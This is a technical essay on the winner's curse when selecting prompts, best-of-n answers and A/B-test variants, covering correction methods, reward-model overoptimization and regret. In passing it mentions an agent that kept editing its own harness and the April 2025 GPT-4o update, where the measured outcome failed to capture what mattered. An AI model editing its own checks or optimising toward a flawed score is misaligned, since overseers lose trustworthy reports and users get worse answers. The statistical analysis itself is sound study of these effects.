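*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) examines prompt selection on three text-classification tasks, using two small models and pools of 105 to 111 candidate prompts. It estimates that each pool behaved like only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. A correction that treated all the prompts as independent lowered the winner's score so much that the result was less accurate than the uncorrected score. A correction based on the estimated number of independent draws was much more accurate.

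This result shows that similarity among candidates makes the winner's curse smaller, for a given number of candidates and a given amount of noise in each score. The preprint instead describes similarity as making the bias worse than in the textbook case.

The count depends on the method used to estimate it. If 100 equally good prompts have errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the part of each error that the prompts don't share accounts for 40% of its variance. The winner's score is then too high by √0.4 × 2.5 ≈ 1.6 standard errors, about the same as with 11 independent prompts. The participation ratio, one of the two methods in the preprint, measures how many separate patterns account for the variation and would give a count of only 2.7.

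Small counts can therefore mislead a team that puts them into the exact formula for the winner's curse. With 100 prompts and 100 test items, the bias on one task reached 8.8 points. A score on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points, so three or four independent draws could produce only about 5 points of bias. The preprint's correction uses a looser upper bound on the highest score, which may be why it works with such low counts.

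Prompts written by a language model had especially little variety. Each added only 0.02 to 0.04 of an independent draw, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for hand-written prompts and for paraphrases. Group size could explain some of the difference, since the ratio falls as a group of similar candidates grows. Even so, 100 prompts from a model may contain fewer than 100 different ideas. Similarity among candidates reduces the luck in the winning score, but it usually also reduces the chance of finding a much better candidate.

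The best way to split a fixed testing budget between more prompts and more test items depends on how much room there is to improve. In the preprint's calculations, almost all of the budget should go to test items when the model is already close to its best possible accuracy on a task. Trying more prompts was worthwhile on a task with more room for improvement, even though each one added little variety.

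### Reporting a search with held-out splits

Cross-validation and larger tests can improve the choice, but a team also needs a trustworthy estimate of how well the winner performs. The simplest method is to choose the winner on half of the evaluation items and report its score on the other half. That score isn't inflated by the choice, but it depends on one random split, and each half is a noisier test than the whole.

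SIREN, a method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, uses many splits instead. It starts when the search is over:

1. The team fixes a shortlist of candidates and takes a set of evaluation items that the search never used.
2. It divides those items randomly in half and scores every candidate on the first half.
3. It converts the scores into weights, so that candidates with higher scores get more weight.
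4. It calculates the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the second half.
5. It repeats this with new splits (ten in the main experiments) and averages the results.

Resampling then produces a confidence interval that accounts for noise in the second half's scores and for how the weights would vary with different items in the first half. Zhang and colleagues found that ignoring the variation in the weights made the intervals too narrow.

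The result applies to a team that picks a candidate at random according to the weights, but most teams deploy the top scorer. The difference is large with the default settings, which make each weight proportional to e raised to the candidate's score, with scores running from 0 to 1. A prompt that gets 40% of questions right therefore receives only about 10% more weight than one that gets 30% right, and SIREN's figure is close to the unweighted average of the shortlist.

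Subtracting the default prompt's score from that average gives an estimate of the proposal bias among the shortlisted prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran SIREN on philosophy and economics questions with 11 models and two search budgets, 44 combinations in all. In 40 of them, the weighted shortlist did worse than the default prompt. In 25 of those 40, the top prompt still scored at least as high as the default. Some of those top prompts may really have been better than the default, while others were probably lucky. A team can't tell which from SIREN's figure, but the figure is a warning that the search was producing mostly harmful proposals.

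Lowering SIREN's temperature setting would make its weights favour high scores more strongly, bringing it closer to what most teams deploy. But when candidates are nearly tied, small changes in the data can then shift most of the weight from one to another, and the confidence intervals become less reliable. In one simulation, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time when the method always picked the top scorer, compared with at least 93.7% with smooth weights.

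In 20 complete reruns of a prompt search on law questions, the returned prompt scored 0.35 points higher on fresh questions than the weighted shortlist. SIREN's default figure may therefore slightly understate the deployed winner's performance.

### When a large validation set is enough

The noise in a validation score shrinks with the square root of the number of items. For some decisions, a set with thousands of items reduces the noise enough that forced-winner bias doesn't matter.

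Zhang and colleagues' main experiments had shortlists of 6 or 10 prompts and at least 1,100 evaluation questions. To see how the choice might have varied, they resampled the questions 10,000 times and recorded which prompt won each time. On the full set of questions, these winners scored an average of only 0.22 points below the best prompt. This estimate of regret suggests that an even larger test would hardly have improved the choice. It doesn't show that the winner's score was accurate, because resampling the same questions repeats any luck they contain.

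But in a simulation from the same paper, with 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, the winner's score was 4.29 points too high, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval around it contained the true value only 49.3% of the time. Even with 10,000 items, the best of 100 independent candidates, all with a true accuracy of 50%, would score about 1.3 points too high.

A bias of about a point matters more when the real gains are small. It hardly matters when tuning improves accuracy by 10 points, but in the checkpoint experiments the real gain was 0.05 points, so an overstatement of 1.29 points made up almost all of the apparent improvement.

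A large validation set also doesn't help with some problems that noise doesn't cause. Schneider and colleagues, summarizing Schröder and colleagues' results, note that larger validation sets reduced the overstatement that comes from picking a winner, but that the part caused by a search adapting to the set could persist. A large set also can't correct for validation items that differ from what users will ask, or protect a team whose sweep left out the default.

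Large benchmarks often can't identify the best candidate with any confidence. *The Leaderboard Lottery* reports that on data modelled on a public leaderboard for language models, the top-ranked model was truly the best only 0 to 58% of the time, depending on the task. Picking the wrong model may matter little if the leading ones are almost equally good. A team with an incumbent only needs to know whether the winner beats the version it already has.

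The team can answer that by auditing those two versions on new items, as it would for a prompt-rewriting loop. Smaller gains take more items to detect. If one version is right and the other wrong on 10% of items, the team needs about 900 items for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points with a conventional 5% test. It needs about 8,000 for a gain of 1 point and about 70,000 for a third of a point. Few teams have that many spare items, so when choosing a checkpoint is likely to gain that little, keeping the final one is usually the sensible default.

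## Best-of-n sampling and the option of a single sample

Best-of-n sampling picks a winner every time a user asks a question. The system draws n answers independently from the same language model, scores each with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. The reward model is a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

Best-of-n sampling always selects one of the n answers, even when all of them are bad. Without it, the user would get one ordinary sample (n = 1) or no answer, which in practice means a refusal or a handover to a person.

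Best-of-n sampling can beat a single sample by a wide margin if the reward model is good, but drawing more answers can make the result worse than a single sample if the reward model is poor. The scores don't show when this happens.

### One sample or no answer

Best-of-n sampling has zero proposal bias relative to one ordinary sample, because all the candidates come from the same model as that sample. In the Gaussian model of a single round, picking the top scorer is therefore at least as good on average as taking one sample. If the scores were pure noise, best-of-n would only waste computation. It does worse than one sample only if the top-scoring answers are worse than the average answer, which requires a reward model that systematically overrates some bad answers.

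When the alternative is giving no answer, the proposal bias depends on the question. On a hard question, most answers may be worse than no answer, and even the best of them may be worse.

An ordinary reward model can't detect this, because it is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual statistical model of those choices depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a question would fit the data equally well. A high score therefore indicates that an answer is better than other answers to the same question, but doesn't establish that it is good.

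In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let the people who compare answers reject all of them. This gives the reward model's score a meaningful zero, above which an answer is acceptable. They tested this on a small model that continues film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier standing in for human judges. False acceptances, meaning returned answers that the reward model scored above zero but the classifier scored below it, rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with the best of 32. Average quality also rose, so the extra samples helped overall, but a score above zero became a weaker guarantee because the reward model had more chances to overrate a bad answer.

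Their remedy raises the required score as the number of draws grows. The system draws 16 answers and returns the best one if it scores at least 0.60. Otherwise it draws 16 more, and the best of all 32 must reach 0.75. If it doesn't, the system can abstain. False acceptances fell to 63, while the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. The published precision figures suggest that the stricter rule also approved about a third fewer good answers, although those figures don't fit the stated number of prompts.

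### How much pressure n applies

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far best-of-n moves away from the base model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the base model, averaged over the answers that best-of-n returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a share u of the base model's answers score below a given answer. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1. The best of n lands below u only if all n samples do, which has probability uⁿ. Best-of-n therefore makes an answer at rank u about n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

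KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Divergence in nats | Chance that the winner outscores a fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when scores have no ties and the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice, as with long free-form text. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

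The derivation does not depend on the true quality of the answers. A reward model that assigned every possible answer a fixed random number would produce the same divergence. With n = 256, its winner would outscore a fresh sample 99.6% of the time, although the winning answer would be no better on average.

### How overrated answers win

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for best-of-n. Any harm therefore comes from ranking mistakes. Even rare mistakes matter, because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as it is in a single sample.

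A simulation by Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, shows how this happens. The model usually gives one of 16 decent answers, with quality from 0.55 to 0.85. In 4% of samples it gives one of eight bad answers, with quality from 0.05 to 0.25. The reward model overrates each bad answer by 0.65, so two of them outscore the best decent one.

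Those two make up only 1% of samples. At least one of them appears in 8% of contests with n = 8 and in 92% with n = 256, and whenever one appears, a bad answer wins. Average quality is about 0.68 with a single sample. It is 0.07 higher with n = 8, the best size tested, and 0.39 lower with n = 256. The winner's score rises as n grows, so a team that watched only the scores would keep increasing n.

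Reward models make mistakes of this kind on real questions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example from the GSM8K maths problems. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. One long, step-by-step answer halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and got the wrong result. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000.

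Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured this problem systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised answers against the smaller models. As the answers diverged further from the original model's output, the gold score first rose and then fell, with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. They called the decline overoptimization.

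More preference data delays the decline, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tried values of n up to 8,192. They found that the highest gold score a team can reach grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. The exact form is uncertain because the logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well, but growth in direct proportion to the data fitted much worse. They conclude that the divergence a team allows should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

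### When best-of-n is the right method

Whether best-of-n is the best way to use a flawed reward model depends on what the team wants to maximise. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) study win rate, the chance that the returned answer is truly better than an ordinary sample, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two typical answers in the wrong order. They prove that if this error is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best win rate that the reward model's accuracy allows, and that no method can do so with substantially fewer samples.

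The result for expected reward, the average true quality of the returned answers, is less favourable. Sriraman and Block describe a 2025 analysis by Huang and colleagues that assumed the reward model's scores have a small average squared error on typical answers. Under that assumption, best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable expected reward, even when n is tuned.

The two measures can disagree because win rate ignores the size of a loss. Suppose best-of-n returns an answer that is better by 1 point in 95% of cases and worse by 50 points in the other 5%. Its win rate is 95%, but it lowers average quality by about 1.6 points. When answers are simply right or wrong, as in most maths tests, a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for both measures.

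Both results depend on tuning n, and the win rate can fall if n is too large, even under Sriraman and Block's assumptions. They propose a variant that limits how strongly the selection can favour answers that are rare under the base model, and prove that its performance doesn't decline as n grows. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a well-tuned best-of-n mostly did at least as well as their more complicated alternative, so a team that can measure the effect of n may not need a different algorithm.

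### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues keep the contest but lower the scores of answers that look unlike those the model usually gives. A reward model is likely to be least reliable on unusual answers, and a large n turns up more of them. The method, which they call caution, has three steps:

1. The base model answers a set of training questions. Nobody has to label the answers.
2. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer, taken from one of its middle layers.
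3. When the system later scores a new answer, it also measures the network's squared prediction error and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward.

The network predicts well on familiar kinds of answers and badly on unfamiliar ones, so a large error suggests that the reward model's score for that answer is unreliable. The penalty moved the wrong laundry answer from 1st place to 996th.

The test of caution used Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The network had been trained only on GSM8K questions. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard contains reasoning tasks from other fields. The table gives percentage accuracy at the best n between 1 and 512 and at n = 512.

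| Score used to pick the winner | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. The best n was chosen from a range that includes n = 1, so a single sample can't have scored above about 79%. The penalised version scored higher than a single sample even at n = 512.

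On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. A penalty can limit the damage from a misleading reward model but can't make the reward informative. On BigBench-Hard, the combined score still lost 7.5 points between its peak and n = 512.

Once the penalty was substantial, its exact strength mattered less. On a scale where 0 means reward only and 1 means penalty only, a weight of 0.2 gave 72.5% accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512, while weights of 0.6 and 0.8 gave 80.2% and 81.0%. Predicting a random network's features instead of the reward model's never gave accuracy above 74.9%.

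Part of the improvement may come from formatting rather than better reasoning. The prompt asked for the final number in a particular format. The answers favoured by the penalty tended to use that format, but the top-ranked wrong answer did not.

Cautious selection also changes only which answer is chosen. It still returns an answer when every candidate is poor, and it doesn't test whether best-of-n sampling does better than a single sample.

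### Choosing n, with one sample as the fallback

The Safe Improvement rule, which Schweisthal and colleagues introduced in October 2026, makes that check. It leaves best-of-n as it is and picks one value of n for all questions, using a log of past questions with one answer each and a measure of how good that answer really was. The rule works as follows:

1. For each logged question, the team draws a pool of extra answers and scores them with the reward model. It doesn't need to know their true quality.
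2. The logged answer's rank in the pool shows how much likelier best-of-n would be to return it. With a share u of the pool below it, the factor is about n·uⁿ⁻¹, as in the derivation of the divergence.
3. For each n on a list (2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256), the team estimates the improvement over n = 1. It starts from a model's predictions of true quality and corrects them with the logged results, weighted by that factor.
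4. It computes a lower confidence bound on each improvement. The bounds hold for all the values of n together, because otherwise one might look good by luck.
5. It picks the n with the highest lower bound. If no bound is above zero, it uses a single sample.

With enough data and the usual 5% error allowance, the rule has at least a 95% chance of choosing an n that performs at least as well as a single sample. In the simulation with overrated answers, it typically chose n = 4 and gained 0.067, close to the best possible gain of 0.071.

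Schweisthal and colleagues also tested the rule on GSM8K with three language models and two reward models, one from OpenAssistant and the newer Skywork. They repeated each test 100 times with different sets of 3,973 logged answers. The table shows the average change in accuracy compared with a single sample, in percentage points. "Highest estimate" picks the n with the largest estimated quality, regardless of uncertainty. The last column gives the share of repetitions in which Safe Improvement chose an n that did worse than a single sample.

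| Reward model and language model | Always n = 256 | Highest estimate | Safe Improvement | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +4.5 | +4.0 | 0% |
| OpenAssistant, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 12% |
| OpenAssistant, Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 14% |
| Skywork, Gemma-2-2B | +23.7 | +22.9 | +20.6 | 0% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | +15.9 | +15.1 | +14.1 | 0% |
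| Skywork, Qwen3.5-4B | +3.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 | 0% |

The choice of reward model mattered far more than the rule for choosing n. With Skywork, the largest n was always the best of these policies, and cautious selection scored 0.9 to 3.1 points lower. With the OpenAssistant model and Qwen, no n beat a single sample. Picking the highest estimate there led to a harmful n in 73% of repetitions, compared with 14% under Safe Improvement.

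That is still well above the nominal 5%. At large n, best-of-n returns answers that a log of ordinary samples rarely contains. With n = 256, the 3,973 logged answers carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones, and the confidence intervals were too narrow. When Schweisthal and colleagues also allowed n = 512, the share of harmful choices rose to 33% for Qwen and 24% for Llama. A team with a log of this size would do better to leave the largest values of n off the list.

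A version that used only the logged results, without a model's predictions, chose a harmful n at most 1% of the time. But it was much more conservative. With Skywork, it gained 8.9 points on Llama instead of 14.1, and 0.4 on Qwen instead of 2.2.

### Stopping before the answer is finished

Safe Improvement can fall back to one sample, but that sample may be bad too. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets the system abandon an answer while the model is still writing it. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and a fallback, such as handing the question to a person, is worth something in between. If the fallback is worth 0.3, the system should stop as soon as the chance of a correct final answer drops below 30%.

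A small network estimates that chance after every token (a word or piece of a word) from the language model's internal state. To train it, Davidov and colleagues let the model finish many answers, checked them, and labelled every partial answer by whether the finished one was correct.

They prove that if the estimates were perfect, this rule would never do worse on average than always finishing or always using the fallback. If it stopped any answers, it would do strictly better than always finishing. It can still lose to a rule that waits until a fixed point before deciding, if answers often recover from a bad start.

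Continuous checking was compared with methods that decide whether to abstain before the answer begins or at a fixed point early on. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems, Phi-3-mini got 16% of questions right without abstaining. When each method abstained on 90% of questions, accuracy on the rest was 64% with continuous checking and 34% with the best alternative. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which got 43% right without abstaining, the figures were 91% and 75%. On GSM8K, where both models already got almost 90% right, abstaining on 10% of questions raised accuracy on the rest to 92%.

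These percentages leave out the correct answers lost through abstention. Out of 100 OlympiadBench questions, Phi-3-mini would normally get 16 right and 84 wrong. With 90 abstentions, it gets about 6 right and 4 wrong, so the system avoids 80 wrong answers but loses about 10 correct ones. On Davidov and colleagues' scale, this trade is worthwhile if the fallback is worth more than about 0.11 on average, and the threshold is lower if wrong answers do active harm.

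Stopping early also saves computation, although less than abstaining before generation starts. At a 10% abstention rate, the rule saved 63 to 86% as many tokens as a method that decided from the question alone. At a 90% rate, it saved 92 to 95% as many.

The estimates carried over between the two sets of maths problems without retraining. In a separate test on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, every completed answer was non-toxic once the system abstained on 30% of the prompts, while the best alternative had to abstain on 60%. All of these experiments generated one answer per question, so they don't show how well the rule would work in a best-of-n contest.

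### When winners become training data

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that best-of-n doesn't change the underlying model. An overrated answer therefore affects only one reply. The same kind of mistake can be selected again on other questions, but the losses don't compound as they did when an agent kept editing its own harness.

This changes if a team repeatedly trains the model on the winners. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of such training makes the model only as good as best-of-n from the original, but further rounds go beyond this. If the model learned to imitate the winners perfectly, two rounds would equal best-of-n² from the original model. Four rounds with n = 4 would equal a single contest with n = 256, so the divergence would grow from 0.64 nats after one round to 4.55 after four. In the simulation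 with overrated answers, the two that outscore every decent answer would go from 1% of the model's output to 92% after four rounds.

Real training imitates the winners imperfectly, and the recent evidence is mixed. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports training a model over repeated rounds to favour correct solutions to maths problems over incorrect ones. With 16 samples per problem, the model improved quickly at first and then overfitted. It also drifted more than twice as far from its starting point as it did with two samples. The paper attributes this to the larger search finding more solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which checking the final answer can't catch.

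Repeated training has also worked without visible damage. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), three rounds of training on correct samples beat one round by 3.2 points on test questions (95% interval 0.2 to 6.2), but by only 0.3 points on questions of a different kind. The three-round version also took more training steps, so the newer samples may not account for the whole gain.

A training pipeline can also skip a question when no candidate is acceptable, which is harder to do when a user is waiting for an answer. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a recommendation model trained on the best of five reasoning traces. Requiring at least one trace that helped predict the user's choice removed only 2.4 to 3.2% of the training examples.

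## Online experiments that ship the winning variant

An A/B test is an experiment on a live product. A company randomly assigns each visitor one of two or more versions of something, such as a web page, an email or a recommendation model, and compares how much people click or buy. It then ships one version to everyone. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but people vary so much that even a test on thousands of them can be noisy.

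Always shipping the top scorer is easier to defend in online experiments than in loops where an agent edits its own software. If there is no prior reason to favour one version and switching costs nothing, the company loses little by shipping the higher scorer, even when the difference is far from statistically significant. The practice is harder to defend when the current version is already well optimised or every change is expensive.

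### Whether there is a default to keep

In the champion-challenger case that Berman and colleagues describe, a company has already tested and improved its default. Most new ideas will probably make no difference, so the company wants to be confident that a candidate is better by enough to justify the change. Their example of picking the best is a one-off study that compares many interventions to guide public policy. That study has no incumbent to lose, so choosing the top scorer does not carry the main risk of forced promotion.

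An experiment can include the default variant without letting it win. *MUSE* (Xu, Qian and Gao, 2025) proposes a way to divide participants between a control group and several treatments. The method picks the winner from the treatments only and uses the control group to estimate the winner's effect. It picks a winner even if every treatment does harm, so the company has to check that the estimated effect is positive before shipping the winner.

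### Two winner's curses and regret

The winner's score can be wrong about two different things. Suppose a company tests its sign-up page against two new ones, with these invented results:

| Version | True sign-up rate | Measured sign-up rate |
|---|---|---|
| Current page | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Page A | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| Page B | 9.8% | 10.6% |

Page B wins with a score 0.8 points above its own true rate, a gap that Berman and colleagues call the selective winner's curse. The same score is only 0.2 points above the true rate of the best page, A, which they call the global winner's curse. The difference between these two gaps, 0.6 points, is the regret from shipping B instead of A.

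This always holds. If m is the winner's score, v its true value and v* the true value of the best option, then

selective − global = (m − v) − (m − v*) = v* − v = regret.

The score m cancels out, so correcting the score cannot change the regret. If the company learned B's true rate and corrected its report from 10.6% to 9.8%, the selective error would vanish and the global error would become −0.6 points, but the regret would still be 0.6 points. Only 0.2 points of the regret come from replacing a better incumbent. The other 0.4 come from missing page A, and the company would also have lost them if it had kept its current page.

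Berman and colleagues pair the global curse with champion-challenger tests and the selective curse with picking the best variant. The first pairing is debatable. The benefit of replacing an incumbent depends on the true value of the version the company ships, so the selective curse matters there too.

### The case for always shipping the higher scorer

In *Test & Roll*, Feit and Berman (2018) consider a company with a fixed number of customers. It tries two versions on some of them and gives everyone else the version that did better. A significance test guards against seeing a difference where none exists, but that mistake costs nothing here, because the company earns the same from two equally good versions.

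More generally, the average regret is the size of the true difference, measured in standard errors of the test, multiplied by the chance of picking the wrong version. If the versions differ by three standard errors, the company picks the wrong one about once in 700 tests. If they differ by a tenth of a standard error, it picks the wrong one almost half the time, but each mistake loses very little. Average regret is highest when the difference is about 0.75 standard errors, where a 23% chance of error produces an average regret of 0.17 standard errors.

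Now suppose the company keeps its incumbent unless a candidate leads by 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance. In the worst case, the candidate is truly 1.65 standard errors better, and the company rejects it about 62% of the time. The average regret is then 1.03 standard errors, six times the previous worst case.

A minimax-regret rule makes the worst-case average regret as small as possible. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024) proves that a threshold of zero does this when a decision-maker compares two averages. A higher threshold increases the worst loss from rejecting good candidates, and a lower one increases the worst loss from accepting bad ones. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) similarly recommends judging medical treatment rules by regret, because hypothesis tests don't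 account for how much harm an error does.

Feit and Berman also show that companies often test on too many people. From 2,101 past website tests, they estimated that click rates average 68%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between versions. They then compared plans for a page with 100,000 expected visitors:

| Plan | Visitors tested per version | Chance of shipping the worse page | Expected clicks |
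|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0 | 50% | 68,000 |
| Most profitable test | 2,284 | 10.0% | 69,536 |
| Conventional test | 18,468 | 3.6% | 69,060 |
| Know the better page in advance | 0 | 0% | 69,693 |

The conventional test is large enough to detect a 2% relative improvement reliably. It makes fewer mistakes but shows the worse page to thousands more people.

In both tests in the table, the company ships the higher scorer whether or not the difference is significant, so comparing them shows the clicks lost by running a large test but not those lost by requiring significance. In the same model, if one page were the incumbent and the company replaced it only after a significant win, the small test would bring in about 260 fewer clicks, a sixth of its gain over choosing at random.

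The recommended test sizes depend heavily on how much the versions differ. In an advertising example with a million customers, Feit and Berman recommend testing 11,391 people with the ad and as many without it. A conventional test to detect a difference of 19 cents in sales per customer would need 4.8 million people in each group. They calculate that the small test would lead to the wrong choice only 6.9% of the time. But they had no data on the ads' effects, so they assumed the same wide range of possible sales for both groups, which implies a typical difference of about $5 per customer. If the true difference were 19 cents, the small test would lead to the wrong choice about 45% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Shipping the higher scorer would still be reasonable, because a wrong choice would lose only 19 cents in sales per customer.

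Minimax regret doesn't avoid this problem. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) finds that the criterion gives no useful guidance on the size of a one-off test unless the company first sets a limit on how large the effect could be, and the recommended size can be sensitive to that limit.

### When the incumbent has a head start or switching is costly

Feit and Berman's general rule is to combine the test result with what the company already knows and ship the version with the higher expected value. This is the same as shipping the higher scorer only if the company had no reason to favour either version before the test and tested both equally.

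Suppose long use has shown that the current page has a click rate of 70%, while new pages average 68% with a standard deviation of 3 points. By the same logic as the Bayes threshold, a new page should measure at least 70.2% in a test on 2,284 visitors to replace the current one, or at least 74.8% in a test on 100. The simple rule of shipping whichever page measures higher is therefore nearly right after a large test but a poor guide after a small one.

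Prior knowledge can also favour the new option. Feit and Berman used 30 past experiments by a retailer to estimate that mailing a catalogue usually pays for itself but loses money in about 23% of campaigns. They expect their plan, which tests 2,472 of 100,000 customers, to bring in about 5% more than a conventional test on 23,818.

Minimax regret does not use this kind of evidence. It gives a large improvement and a large loss equal weight, which a company has no reason to do if most of its last fifty ideas failed.

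Switching costs weaken the argument even when candidates do no harm. In Berman and colleagues' model of experiments on Optimizely, an A/B testing platform, 82% of the versions have no effect. If a company tests nine versions that have no effect alongside its incumbent, one of the nine will score highest 90% of the time. Shipping it gains nothing, but the company still has to build and maintain the change, and users have to get used to it. The company should therefore ship a winner only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of switching.

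A company can ship the winning variant to only some of its users. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2022) argues that average regret can lead to undesirable choices because it is too sensitive to luck in the sample. The paper instead minimises the average of squared regret, which counts large losses more heavily. The resulting rule gives the new treatment to a fraction of people that grows with the strength of the evidence. A gradual rollout could work similarly.

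All these calculations are also valid only if the measured outcome captures what the company cares about, and it did not when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Correcting the winner's score

A company that has chosen a winner may still want a better estimate of the winner's value. Berman and colleagues compared several ways to get one in simulated experiments with two versions and 20 to 100 participants.

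Cross-fitting divides the data in half, picks the winner on one half and scores it on the other. It then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. The bootstrap draws many artificial datasets from the real one, estimates how far the winner's score overshoots in them, and subtracts that amount from the winner's actual score. Shrinkage pulls each version's score toward the average of all versions.

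The best method depends on Cohen's d, the true difference between the versions divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes:

| Cohen's d | Least biased | Lowest average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting or bootstrap | Shrinkage or no correction |
| 0.8 or more | No correction | No correction |

Nobody knows d before the test, and the result gives a noisy estimate of it afterwards. Online experiments are usually near the top of the table. In a second simulation, based on Optimizely data with 5,700 participants and up to ten versions, the best two versions differed by an average of 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations. Cross-fitting was the least biased method with few versions, while shrinkage and the bootstrap became competitive as the number of versions grew.

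Picking the highest uncorrected score gave the lowest regret in every simulation where the choice mattered. Methods that choose a winner using only half of the data make more mistakes. When the true difference equals one standard error of the full test, they pick the wrong version 24% of the time, compared with 16% when using all the data. The sensible approach is to choose with all the data and correct only the reported value.

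However, the Optimizely simulation is weak evidence about mature products. Every version had the same chance of being ineffective, and the average effect of the remaining versions was close to zero, so no incumbent started with an advantage. The regret figures also left out switching costs.

Removing bias can stop a good change from shipping. A correction usually makes the estimate more variable, so a good change is less likely to pass when a company requires a statistically significant improvement over its incumbent. Suppose a candidate's true gain is three standard errors when all the data is used. It then has an 85% chance of passing a conventional 5% test. If the company uses half of the data to choose the winner and tests the gain on the other half, the standard error grows by a factor of √2 and the chance falls to 56%. Confidence intervals that are wider than necessary also make good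 changes less likely to ship. Berman and colleagues propose a method that adjusts its intervals when the leading versions are nearly tied, and in their simulations its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

### Adding up the gains of launched features

Many companies launch a feature only if its test shows a significant improvement, then add up the measured gains to estimate a team's contribution for the year. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) studies the bias in these totals. They are too high on average because, as with any cutoff, results inflated by luck are more likely to pass.

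Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner’s Curse*, builds on their work in a proof written at Amazon. Let a feature have true effect Δ and let its test have standard error e. If the company launches it only when the measured effect exceeds k, the average overstatement among launches is

e × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (k − Δ)/e.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The expression is positive for every threshold. With the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, a launched feature with no true effect is overestimated by 2.34 standard errors on average. The average overestimate falls to 0.80 standard errors when the true effect equals the threshold, and to 0.05 when the true effect is four standard errors.

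These overestimates accumulate when a company adds up the effects of many features. If 100 launched features each have a true effect exactly at the launch bar, the total is too high by about 80 standard errors of a single test. The random error in the total is about ten of these standard errors, because independent errors partly offset one another. The company would therefore report a total that is far too high, with a confidence interval that makes it look precise.

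Lee and Shen correct the total by estimating its bias and subtracting it, but their method doesn't provide estimates for individual features.

Repeating each winning test on new users would remove the selection bias directly, but it takes a lot of traffic. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns*, a community project, retested popular design ideas such as rounded buttons because many claims of large gains rest on small experiments. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (2026) reports that the project's eight tests had a median of 2.4 million users. Even these tests were too small to give precise enough estimates of the effects on revenue per user or the share of visitors who buy something.

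### Shrinking each estimate toward a prior

Shrinkage is an easier correction because it uses results the company already has. A company can estimate from past experiments how much true effects usually vary, then pull each new measurement toward the average effect. *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, a statistics blog post, recommends this approach in response to a question about Airbnb's experiments.

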